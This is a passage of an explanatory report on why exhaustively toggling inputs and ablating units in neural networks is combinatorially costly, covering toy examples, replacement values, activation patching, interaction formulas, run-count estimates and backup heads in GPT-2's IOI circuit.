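# The combinatorial cost of toggling input features and ablating units in neural networks

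## Testing every combination in a small network

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, but doesn't specify what any part of the network is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out afterwards, often by changing something, running the network again, and seeing what happens.

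Experimenters mostly either switch an input feature on or off or disable one part of the network. If the network is small enough, they can try every combination of these changes and record all the results. Each extra feature or part doubles the number of runs, so this is impractical for large networks. Researchers instead use methods that need fewer runs, but all of these have limitations, which are easiest to see by comparison with a network whose complete results fit on a page.

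### Three features and two units

Take a network that receives three yes/no facts about an object: whether it is red, whether it is round and whether it is striped. Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Inside are two units. A unit is any internal part that an experimenter can intervene on separately. Here the units are single neurons; in a language model they may also be attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. The number a unit produces on a given input is its activation. The whole network is three lines long:

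- A = ReLU(red − striped)
- B = round
- y = min(1, A + B)

ReLU (short for rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The last line adds the two activations and caps the output y at 1. Computing the output from the input once, in order, is a forward pass, or simply a run. Eight forward passes cover every possible object:

| Red | Round | Striped | A | B | Output y |
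|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Feature toggling means comparing rows that differ in one feature and noting how a unit or the output changes. B copies "round". A is on for objects that are red and not striped. An experimenter who started from the first row and toggled one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that stripes don't affect A. Adding stripes to a featureless object leaves A at 0, because stripes change A only when the object is red.

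Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, includes a tool for toggling input features. The tool replaces each feature with a baseline value (zero by default) and records the change in one chosen neuron. Users can also group features and replace each group together, for example to test regions of an image rather than single pixels.

Toggling inputs and watching the output does not show how the units in between behave. Suppose a second network has the same B, but replaces A with a unit C = ReLU(red − striped − round) and outputs C + B with no cap. It gives the same output as the first network for all eight objects, but a red, round, unstriped object switches on both units in the first network and only B in the second.

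Ablation exposes the difference. To ablate a unit is to remove its contribution by overwriting its activation, most simply with 0. For the red, round, unstriped object, the first network gives:

| Ablated | A | B | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating either unit alone doesn't change the output, because the other unit is enough to reach the cap. Ablating both reduces the output to 0. Someone who ablated only one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters for this object. The part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't explain is called an interaction. In the second network, ablating B alone reduces the output to 0.

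Eight inputs times four choices of what to ablate makes 32 runs, and here are all their outputs:

| Red, round, striped | Intact | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

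These 32 numbers leave nothing unknown about how the network responds to its three features and to the loss of its two units.

### Metrics and gradients

This network outputs a single number, but a language model outputs tens of thousands, one score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The experimenter therefore has to pick a metric, a single number for judging an intervention. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared several metrics and recommended the logit difference. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", that would be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". They considered the probability of "Paris" a worse choice because it can miss units that make the right answer less likely.

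A metric also has a gradient, which gives, for each activation, the rate at which the metric changes when that activation moves by a tiny amount. One backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back towards the input, computes all these rates at once. For an object with none of the three features, A + B is 0, well below the cap, so raising B by 0.01 raises y by 0.01, a rate of 1. For the red, round, unstriped object, A + B is 2 and the cap applies, so a small change to either unit leaves y unchanged and both rates are 0. Estimates of ablation effects that need little compute start from these rates.

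### What to put in a unit's place

Overwriting an activation requires a value to write, and the choice is less innocent than it looks.

Zero ablation sets a unit to 0, which assumes that 0 means "no information". That is true in the example but may not be in a trained model, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value to the model for that reason. Mean ablation uses the unit's average over some set of inputs, which assumes that the average fairly represents "no information". Over the eight objects, A averages 0.25 and B averages 0.5, so mean-ablating both on the red, round, unstriped object gives an output of 0.75, where zero ablation gave 0. Resample ablation uses the unit's value on some other input, which assumes that the other input differs in the respects that matter. The output is 0 if the other object is only striped, but 1 if it is only round.

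So the same input and the same two units yield 0, 0.75 or 1, depending on the replacement. How much this choice matters varies among real models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports ablating the 1% of units most involved in grammatical agreement, once with zeros and once with means. In five language models, the drops in performance across grammatical phenomena correlated almost perfectly between the two methods (0.988 to 0.999), but in GPT-2 the correlation was only 0.541. The five models have average activations very close to zero, so the two replacements are nearly the same number, whereas GPT-2's averages are often far from zero.

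*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the gap between zero and mean ablation by splitting an activation into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A unit that always outputs roughly the same number can therefore look vital under zero ablation while carrying no information about the input. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found what looks like an example. Zeroing 12 selected neurons in the small language model Qwen3-0.6B cut its margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions barely changed the margin. The neurons' activations had a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation from their average of 0.12. The model needed their roughly constant output, but there is no sign that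 they held information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

Part of the damage can also come from the replacement value sending a false signal to the rest of the network. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that hurts the model's performance least. On this account, any extra damage from another constant comes from the false signal, since no constant carries information about the input.

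*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all these replacements on one scale, defined by a pair of contrasting inputs. For example, A is 1 on a red unstriped object and 0 on a red striped one. When the network runs on the unstriped object, a dose of +1 leaves A at its own value, 0 sets it halfway between the two values, and −1 gives it its value on the striped object. Zero ablation of A is then a dose of −1, and mean ablation, which sets A to 0.25, is a dose of −0.5. The output falls to 0 under zero ablation and to 0.25 under mean ablation because the doses differ. In a language model, the dose that zero or mean ablation delivers also varies from prompt to prompt, without anyone having chosen it.

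Activation patching is the version of ablation in which the replacement value comes from a run on a deliberately chosen contrasting prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the advantage with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both are in English and concern the location of a landmark, so swapping an activation between them tests only for the difference, which is the landmark itself. The experimenter runs the model once on each prompt and stores the activations, then runs it once more for each unit tested, with that unit's value copied from the other prompt's run.

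Copying the contrasting value into the original run tests whether the unit was necessary there, while copying the original value into the contrasting run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. The two tests can give opposite answers. In the example network, if the original input is the red, round, unstriped object and the contrast is a striped object that is neither red nor round, copying A's 0 into the original run leaves the output at 1, so A is not necessary. Copying A's 1 into the contrasting run raises the output from 0 to 1, so A is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda trace this pattern to an OR gate, where either of two units is enough to produce the behaviour. With an AND gate the pattern reverses, because removing either unit breaks the behaviour and restoring only one does not bring it back.

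### Activations the network never produces

Mean ablation sets A to 0.25, a value it does not take for any of the eight objects. This is harmless here because the rest of the network only performs one addition and caps the result. In a large model, training does not constrain how later layers respond to an activation they have never received.

Even copying genuine values can cause this. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how with a geometric example. Suppose two neurons' joint activations always fall within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and that one input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the first input into a run on the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin. No input produces this pair, although each value occurs naturally. The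 example network avoids this problem only because all four combinations of A and B occur on ordinary inputs.

Some of these departures make no difference, because later layers ignore the direction in which the activation has moved. Others could activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, so that the patch produces the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. To study how to detect this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models and kept them inactive on every test prompt. Measuring the distance from a patched activation to its nearest natural neighbours did not identify the false successes, and on one of the tasks it did worse than chance in every model.

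In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, the worry looks mostly theoretical, because at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on pushing later neurons outside their usual range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes depended on this in one setting, where an optimiser searched for a patch but could not use the directions that carry the genuine signal. These rates may be too low, because the check is unreliable when each neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual.

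### What a complete table settles

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested a very small transformer on every possible input. The model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. That allows 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and four numbers was the longest input they could feasibly check in full. The average accuracy across 151 separately trained copies was 99.92%, with no sampling error because every input was tested. The test treats the model as a black box, so it doesn't show how the model finds the largest number.

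Adding internal interventions can still leave many explanations for the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They enumerated its sub-networks, deleting everything outside each one, and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these, they searched for ways to label the neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found 536 on average. None of the other networks they trained, which varied in size, had exactly one such explanation.

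Hundreds of incompatible explanations fit the complete response table. This should bother someone who wants to know why the network gives the answers it gives, though Méloux and colleagues concede that it may not bother someone who only wants to predict or steer the network, since any explanation that lets them do so will serve.

The table also covers only the feature values used to build it. If red × (1 − striped) replaces unit A in the example, all 32 runs give the same results. But for an object that is half red and half striped, with 0.5 for each feature, the original A gives 0 and the replacement gives 0.25. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that activation patching has the same limit, since its results apply only to the kinds of prompt that the experimenter tried.

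### Reading the weights instead

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) decode small networks from the pattern of positive and negative weights, without running them. One of their networks has 16 yes/no inputs and 16 hidden neurons, and learned a formula that is true when both inputs are on in at least one of eight specified pairs. Testing every combination of inputs and ablations in this network would take 2³² runs, over four billion.

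Training gave the two inputs in each pair nearly identical weights on the neurons that count towards "true". Inputs 3 and 11, for instance, share positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Each of these neurons adds up its inputs, subtracts a threshold and applies ReLU, so two inputs that share all six produce a strong signal together. Neuron 4 also serves three other pairs, which is why looking at neurons one at a time is confusing. Inputs 3 and 4, which are not a pair, overlap on only two of the six neurons, and a neuron with a negative output weight helps cancel the false signal they produce.

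The decoding method is simple. It ignores the signs of the first-layer weights and pairs each input with the one whose weights correlate most closely with its own. When the network had enough training data to learn its formula well, this nearly always recovered the entire formula. However, the method assumes that the formula consists of pairs, and most of Adler and colleagues' evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) instead uses a training procedure that permits only networks that exactly compute combinations of AND, OR and XOR.

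Takehi and colleagues reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could tell from a small network's weights which game it had learned to play. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers of about 125,000 weights, supplied as plain text. The model did the local arithmetic well. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it found the split in the output layer between vehicles and animals. When Ahmed shuffled the order of the labels, the model still found the split in its new position, but it named the classes as if they were in their usual order and misidentified every pair it interpreted. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photographs. These were mostly single runs of one model, and GPT-6 Astra might have done better.

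## Interactions, and how many experiments they require

For the red, round, unstriped object, only ablating A and B together changed the output. Two definitions quantify the effect that ablating each unit alone did not reveal.

### Drops and interactions

For any set of units S, the drop D(S) is the metric of the intact network minus the metric after ablating every unit in S. In the example, D(A) = 0, D(B) = 0 and D(A, B) = 1. The drop of the empty set is 0. A drop can be negative, which means that the network does better without those units.

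The interaction of a pair is the joint drop minus the two single drops:

I(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B)

For A and B this comes to 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. With three units, the experimenter has to take away the pair interactions as well as the single drops, and the formula becomes:

I(A, B, C) = D(A, B, C) − D(A, B) − D(A, C) − D(B, C) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

The single drops are added back because each is part of two pair drops, so subtracting all three pair drops subtracts each single drop twice instead of once.

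The same pattern of alternating signs covers a set T of any size. Add up D(R) over every subset R of T, with a plus sign if T has an even number of units more than R and a minus sign if it has an odd number:

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) D(R), summed over all subsets R of T

Here |T| is the number of units in T, also called the order of the interaction. For a single unit, I and D are equal. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply this definition to the attention heads of language models in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The formula is the Möbius transform, which they credit to a 1964 paper by the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota.

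Interactions defined this way add back up to the drops. The drop of any set equals the sum of all the interactions inside it:

D(S) = Σ I(T), summed over all non-empty subsets T of S

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove this for activation patching in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* by counting how often each drop appears when every interaction on the right-hand side is written in terms of drops. A given drop, D(R), appears once for each set T that contains R and fits inside S. Its sign is positive if T has an even number of units beyond R and negative if the number is odd. If S has two units that R lacks, there is one copy with no extra units, two with one extra unit and one with both, so the copies sum to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. For k missing units the sum is (1 − 1)^k, which is 0 unless k is 0. Every smaller drop therefore cancels, leaving only D(S).

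This decomposition holds for any network, metric and replacement value, because it only rewrites the drops in another form. With n units, it converts 2^n − 1 drops into 2^n − 1 interactions, and it can convert them back. The conversion alone saves no runs, but the experimenter can save runs when there is reason to believe that many interactions are zero. The most convenient assumption is additivity, which means that all interactions between two or more units are zero and every joint drop is the sum of the single drops. If additivity holds, n single ablations and one intact run are enough to predict the results of all 2^n experiments.

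### Four pairs of units

Additivity fails in more than one way. In each row below, units h1 and h2 both have activation 1, and ablation sets them to 0.

| Output | D(h1) | D(h2) | D(h1, h2) | I(h1, h2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = h1 + h2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| y = min(1, h1 + h2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| y = max(0, h1 + h2 − 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| y = 2·h1 − h1·h2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | +1 |

The first pair is additive. The second is redundant, like A and B, because either unit is enough. The network needs both units in the third pair, so ablating either one takes the output to 0. The single drops therefore add up to 2, although the joint drop is only 1. Ranking units by single ablations would show no effect for the redundant pair and count the same damage twice for the jointly needed pair.

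Rearranging the formula shows that I(h1, h2) is the drop from ablating h1 when h2 is already ablated, minus the drop from ablating h1 in the intact network. A positive interaction therefore means that each unit matters more once the other is ablated, and a negative one means that it matters less.

A positive interaction can occur without redundancy, as in the fourth row, where h2 harms the output only while h1 is present. Ablating h2 alone improves the output from 1 to 2, while ablating it after h1 changes nothing. The drop from ablating h2 therefore rises from −1 to 0, which makes the interaction +1, even though neither unit can substitute for the other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found pairs of heads like this in a real language model.

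An interaction also depends on the metric and on the replacement value. If the experimenter measures A + B before the cap, the single drops for the red, round, unstriped object are both 1, the joint drop is 2, and the interaction is 0. If the experimenter keeps the cap but uses mean ablation, both single drops are still 0 and the joint drop is 0.25, so the interaction is 0.25 instead of 1. A claim that two heads interact is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the metric and the ablation method.

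Ablating units one at a time, and then restoring them one at a time in a broken run, would catch both the AND gates and the OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. But these two sweeps can still miss a combination of the gates. Suppose the output of a four-unit network is 1 if h1 and h2 are both on or if h3 and h4 are both on. When all four are on, ablating any single unit leaves the other pair working, so the output doesn't change. Restoring a single unit when all four are off also has no effect, because its partner is still off. Ablating h1 and h3 together would reveal their effect, because it disables both pairs.

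When any one of three units can produce the output alone, even ablating them in pairs doesn't reveal their role. All the single and pair drops are 0, and the interaction of the triple is 1. With n such units, the output changes only when all n are ablated, so an experimenter who stops at some fixed order always risks missing a larger group of redundant units.

### The red, round and striped features

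The same arithmetic works for toggling input features, and *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) uses it that way. Start from an object with none of the three features. For each set of features, record how far the output rises after switching that set on, and compute interactions from these rises instead of from drops:

| Features switched on | Rise in output y | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 |
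| Round | 1 | 1 |
| Striped | 0 | 0 |
| Red, round | 1 | −1 |
| Red, striped | 0 | −1 |
| Round, striped | 1 | 0 |
| Red, round, striped | 1 | 1 |

The interactions amount to a formula for the network that needs neither a ReLU nor a cap:

y = red + round − red × round − red × striped + red × round × striped

The formula gives the right output for all eight objects. It also shows that adding stripes changes the output for only one of the four combinations of red and round. On an object that is red but not round, stripes bring in the term −red × striped, and the output falls from 1 to 0. Stripes change nothing on a featureless object, because "striped" has no term of its own, and they change nothing on an object that is only round. On an object that is both red and round, the pair term and the triple term cancel, so the output stays the same.

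"Red" and "round" have an interaction of −1 here, whereas A and B, the units that respond to them, had +1. The signs differ because the features are added and the units are removed. Either feature is enough to switch the output on, so adding the second raises the output less than expected, and ablating the second unit lowers it more than expected. Some researchers count the units they keep and others count the units they ablate, so they can report opposite signs for the same pair. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, count the units they keep, so their redundant pairs are negative and their jointly needed pairs, which they call synergistic, are positive. In this report, D always counts what the experimenter ablates.

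### Parity

The parity of n inputs is 1 if an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise. If each input is a fair coin flip, knowing all but one of them gives no information about the output. Aghilar and colleagues work through the case of three inputs. They keep some of the true inputs, fill in the rest at random and measure the squared error. The expected error is 1/2 with zero, one or two true inputs and 0 with all three, so adding the first two inputs appears not to help, whatever the order.

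This makes parity a standard hard case in the theory of learning. Suppose that the parity depends on only k of n switches, and a learner has to work out which ones from random examples. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the parity of a wrong set of switches has no correlation with the output, even if the set is wrong by only one switch, so the learner can't tell when a guess is close. With 3 relevant switches out of 20, a learner that relies on such correlations has to try all 1,140 possible sets, though other kinds of learner may not. According to *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), the number of examples needed to identify the right set grows only like k log n. Researchers believe that the computation needed by a method that can tolerate some noise grows much faster, like n raised to a power proportional to k, which is not much better than trying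 every subset.

An experimenter who can flip the switches can find the relevant ones much more easily than a learner who only watches. Flipping a relevant switch always changes the output, whatever the other switches are doing, and flipping an irrelevant one never does, so one starting run and n toggles are enough to identify every relevant switch. The observer cannot find them by averaging, because each relevant switch raises the output for half of the settings of the other switches and lowers it for the other half, which makes its average effect exactly zero.

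But we can know which switches matter without knowing what they do together. Starting from all inputs off, each single input has an interaction of 1, each pair −2, each triple 4 and each set of four −8, so the interactions get larger in magnitude as the order goes up. When three inputs are on, the single effects add up to 3, including the pairs brings the total to −3, and including the triple brings it to the correct answer, 1. Stopping at pairs gives a worse prediction than assuming that the output never changes.

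Reducing the interactions to one score per pair doesn't fix this. Aghilar and colleagues prove that, for three-input parity, some well-known pairwise scores are exactly zero for every pair, so they miss the three-way effect. Others give pairs values of plus or minus 1/4, which makes the three-way effect look like several two-way effects.

### Counting the runs

The number of experiments depends on which sets the experimenter wants to test, and there are three cases.

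- **One at a time.** Ablating each of n units separately takes n runs, plus one for the intact network. The cost is linear, so twice as many units means twice as many runs.
- **Every set up to a fixed size k.** This takes n runs for the single units, n(n − 1)/2 for the pairs, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 for the triples, and so on up to k. For a fixed k the cost is polynomial. With many units, doubling n roughly quadruples the number of pairs and multiplies the number of triples by eight.
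- **Every subset.** Each unit is either intact or ablated, which gives 2^n runs. The cost is exponential. One more unit doubles it, and doubling n squares it.

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The table shows how long each kind of search would take at 1,000 runs a second, first for a single prompt and then for an average over 1,000 prompts.

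| Heads ablated together | Number of sets | Time for one prompt | Time for 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 144 | 0.14 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| Two | 10,296 | 10 seconds | 2.9 hours |
| Three | 487,344 | 8 minutes | 5.6 days |
| Four | 17,178,876 | 4.8 hours | 199 days |
| Eight | 3.8 × 10^12 | 119 years | 119,000 years |
| Any number | 2.2 × 10^43 | 7 × 10^32 years | 7 × 10^35 years |

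In a model of this size, testing all pairs takes little compute, and testing all triples is feasible. Testing all sets of four is possible with a long wait or a lot of hardware. Testing all sets of eight is impractical, even though the number of experiments grows only polynomially. The experiments in the last row would take more than 10^22 times the age of the universe even for one prompt, so faster chips would not make them feasible.

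The compute needed to patch every unit one at a time grows linearly with the number of components, although people sometimes describe brute-force activation patching as exponential. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) state this correctly in *AtP*, and explain that the sweep becomes prohibitive because a large model has so many components. The number of potential interactions does grow exponentially, so Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) are right to say in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that analyzing them exhaustively is infeasible. A faster way of estimating single effects speeds up the linear sweep, but does not by itself help with the interactions that the sweep leaves out.

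A linear sweep can still pick up some interactions if the experimenter already suspects a particular set of units. Gong and colleagues are interested in backup heads, which do nothing until another head fails. A perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head in the intact model, with the same activation, the same gradient and the same single drop of zero. So they ablate the suspected main heads, S, and then measure every other head twice, once with S present and once with S gone. The decomposition tells them what the difference means. For a head u, it is the sum of every interaction that links u to one or more members of S, at all orders:

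D(S and u) − D(S) − D(u) = Σ I(R and u), summed over all non-empty subsets R of S

With three main heads removed from GPT-2 small, 141 candidates remain. Two reference runs and two runs per candidate make 284 runs for each prompt, far fewer than the 10,296 needed for all pairs. However, the experimenter learns only the candidate's total interaction with S, not which member of S it was backing up, and positive and negative interactions within that total can cancel. The method also needs a good guess for S, without which the experimenter has to search over sets.

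### How far full enumeration can go

At 1,000 runs a second, an experimenter can test every subset of 26 units in a day, 34 units in a year and 41 units in a century. A computer a million times faster adds about 20 units to each figure.

Researchers sometimes enumerate every subset of a small, hand-picked group. Aghilar and colleagues chose ten heads in GPT-2 small and ran all 1,024 subsets on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They used 30 prompts and repeated the experiment with five different draws of prompts. This took about 21 minutes in total on a single CPU, or roughly 120 prompts a second. They also studied a group of 26 heads, which has 325 pairs instead of 45, and 67 million subsets instead of 1,024. Repeating the experiment on all of these subsets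 at the same speed would take about 2.6 years.

The pair interaction I(h1, h2) is measured with the other eight heads intact. The complete table for ten heads also contains the same four combinations of h1 and h2 with any subset of the other eight heads ablated, so its 1,024 runs give 2^8 = 256 versions of every pair interaction. Aghilar and colleagues score each pair by its largest positive and largest negative versions. An experimenter who tests pairs only in the intact model gets one of these versions, and the other 255 differ from it because of higher-order interactions.

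Enumerating every subset of units also takes a lot of computation in small networks. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) applied ablation, an idea borrowed from neuroscience, to a network that recognises handwritten digits and has hidden layers of 20 and 10 units. They ablated units singly and in pairs, and found that pairs did more damage than the sum of the single ablations. Thirty units have only 435 pairs but about 1.07 billion subsets. Meyes and colleagues measured accuracy on 10,000 test images, so testing every subset would take more than 10 trillion forward passes. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) made a similar comparison between single and simultaneous lesions in a small network that plays an arcade game. Their work was also motivated by the study of the brain, where running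 the full set of experiments is impossible.

Toggling input features makes the grid larger. With n features and m units, each combination of features must be run with each combination of ablated units, so the total is 2^n × 2^m = 2^(n+m) runs. The example sentence about Mary and John has 12 words. Masking every combination of words while ablating every combination of ten heads takes 2^22 runs, about 4.2 million, or 70 minutes at 1,000 runs a second. With all 144 heads, it takes 2^156 runs, about 9 × 10^46.

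These counts assume that each unit has only two settings. To check whether the replacement value matters, an experimenter could test each head intact, zeroed and set to its mean. Testing every combination for n heads then takes 3ⁿ runs instead of 2ⁿ, so ten heads need 59,049 runs instead of 1,024.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that any method guaranteed to account for every interaction is intractable for the models people care about today, though an exact answer to a narrower question may need much less than the full table.

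### Finer units and more prompts

The number of units depends partly on how the experimenter divides the model. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse units, such as whole layers, and moving to heads or neurons later. Treating each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers of heads as one unit leaves 4,096 subsets, which take about four seconds to test on one prompt. But a coarse unit can hide the effects of its parts. If one head in a layer raises the metric by 1 and another lowers it by 1, ablating the whole layer may show no effect, giving the experimenter no reason to test the heads separately.

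Ablating every combination of neurons takes far longer than ablating each neuron individually. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each layer, or 36,864 in total. For a single prompt, ablating each neuron takes 37 seconds, ablating every pair takes eight days, and ablating every triple takes 265 years.

All of these figures must be multiplied by the number of prompts, which is hard to reduce because effects vary so much between prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts to study the IOI task. For each head, they measured how much of the correct behaviour returned after they copied the head's original value into a run on the contrasting prompt. For 22 of the 26 heads that earlier researchers had linked to the task, the standard deviation of this effect across prompts was larger than its average, so an estimate from a handful of prompts could easily have had the wrong sign.

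Higher-order interactions also need more precision, because they combine more measurements. I(T) uses 2 runs for a single unit, 4 for a pair and 1,024 for a set of ten. If each run has an independent error of the same size, the error in the interaction grows by a factor of √2 with each order and reaches 32 times the error of one run at order ten. Keeping the error constant would require doubling the number of prompts for each additional order. In practice, experimenters use the same prompts for all the runs, so some of the error is shared and cancels.

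Large models combine all these problems. Kramár and colleagues count a neuron separately at each position in the text, because an experimenter can intervene on it at one token and leave it alone at the next. By that count, Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, has 2.7 × 10^9 neuron nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At 1,000 runs a second, a very optimistic rate for a model that large, ablating each node once would take 31 days. Averaging over 100 prompts would take more than eight years, and testing every pair on a single prompt would take about 115 million years.

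## Interactions measured in trained networks

If the units in trained networks barely interacted, single ablations would predict the results of all joint ablations, and these counts would not matter. Most of the evidence on how strongly units interact comes from GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where researchers found a large interaction by accident.

### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

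Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. They identified 26 attention heads that form a circuit, meaning a subset of the network that accounts for a behaviour. Heads in the early layers detect that "John" appears twice. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this information to steer later heads away from "John". Three name mover heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. The logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average.

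They found the name movers by working backwards from the output. For one head at a time, they replaced the signal that reaches the output without passing through other heads. The replacement was the head's signal on a sentence with three unrelated names. This showed that three heads normally raise the logit difference substantially, while two others, the negative name movers, lower it.

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated their search with the name movers ablated, other heads were writing the name, and one negative name mover had switched from lowering the logit difference to raising it. They kept the eight heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a choice they call arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like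 name movers, but another mostly copies the wrong name.

The usual test of a circuit, ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives, would not have revealed the backups. The 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference in this test, and a smaller circuit without the backups and negative name movers came even closer to the full model. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test called completeness, which requires the circuit and the whole model to perform similarly after any set of the circuit's heads is ablated from both.

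There are too many such sets to test them all, so they sampled ten at random. The circuit and the model stayed close for these sets and for each group of heads. But a short search that built sets one head at a time to maximize the gap found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

Something similar happens in the MLPs, the layers of neurons that alternate with the attention layers. The model could still do the task after losing any one MLP except the first, but not after losing all the MLPs that follow the first.

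### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors redundancy. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same kind of compensation in language models trained without dropout. When one attention layer was ablated, another compensated. Researchers now call this self-repair.

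Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual heads on ordinary text. A head can raise the logit of the next word by writing to the output directly or by changing what later layers do. The direct part is easy to calculate, because the network adds up the outputs of all its parts before the last step. If nothing downstream responded to the ablation, the logit would change by exactly the direct part. Any difference is self-repair:

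self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 directly, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Across a million tokens of text, many attention heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, as did heads in other model families. When a head was ablated, the rest of the model usually compensated only partly, and the amount varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it barely compensated at all, while on others it overcompensated and the prediction improved.

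Some of this repair comes from LayerNorm, which rescales the sum of all the outputs to a standard size before the network's last step. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that is left, including whatever else points to the right answer. Two heads can therefore interact even if neither changes its output in response to the other. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. How often the amplification occurs depends on the value that replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, it occurred 91% of the time under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and always under zero ablation.

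### Patching in two directions

Testing whether a head is necessary gives its drop, D(u). Testing whether it is sufficient, by copying its original value into the contrasting run, gives a recovery, R(u), the amount by which the metric rises. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the drop and the recovery differ by an interaction between the head and the rest of the model:

D(u) = R(u) + INT(u)

INT(u) = Y(all) − Y(all but u) − Y(only u) + Y(none)

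Y is the metric, and the brackets show which parts of the model have their original values. The drop is Y(all) − Y(all but u), the recovery is Y(only u) − Y(none), and INT is the difference between them.

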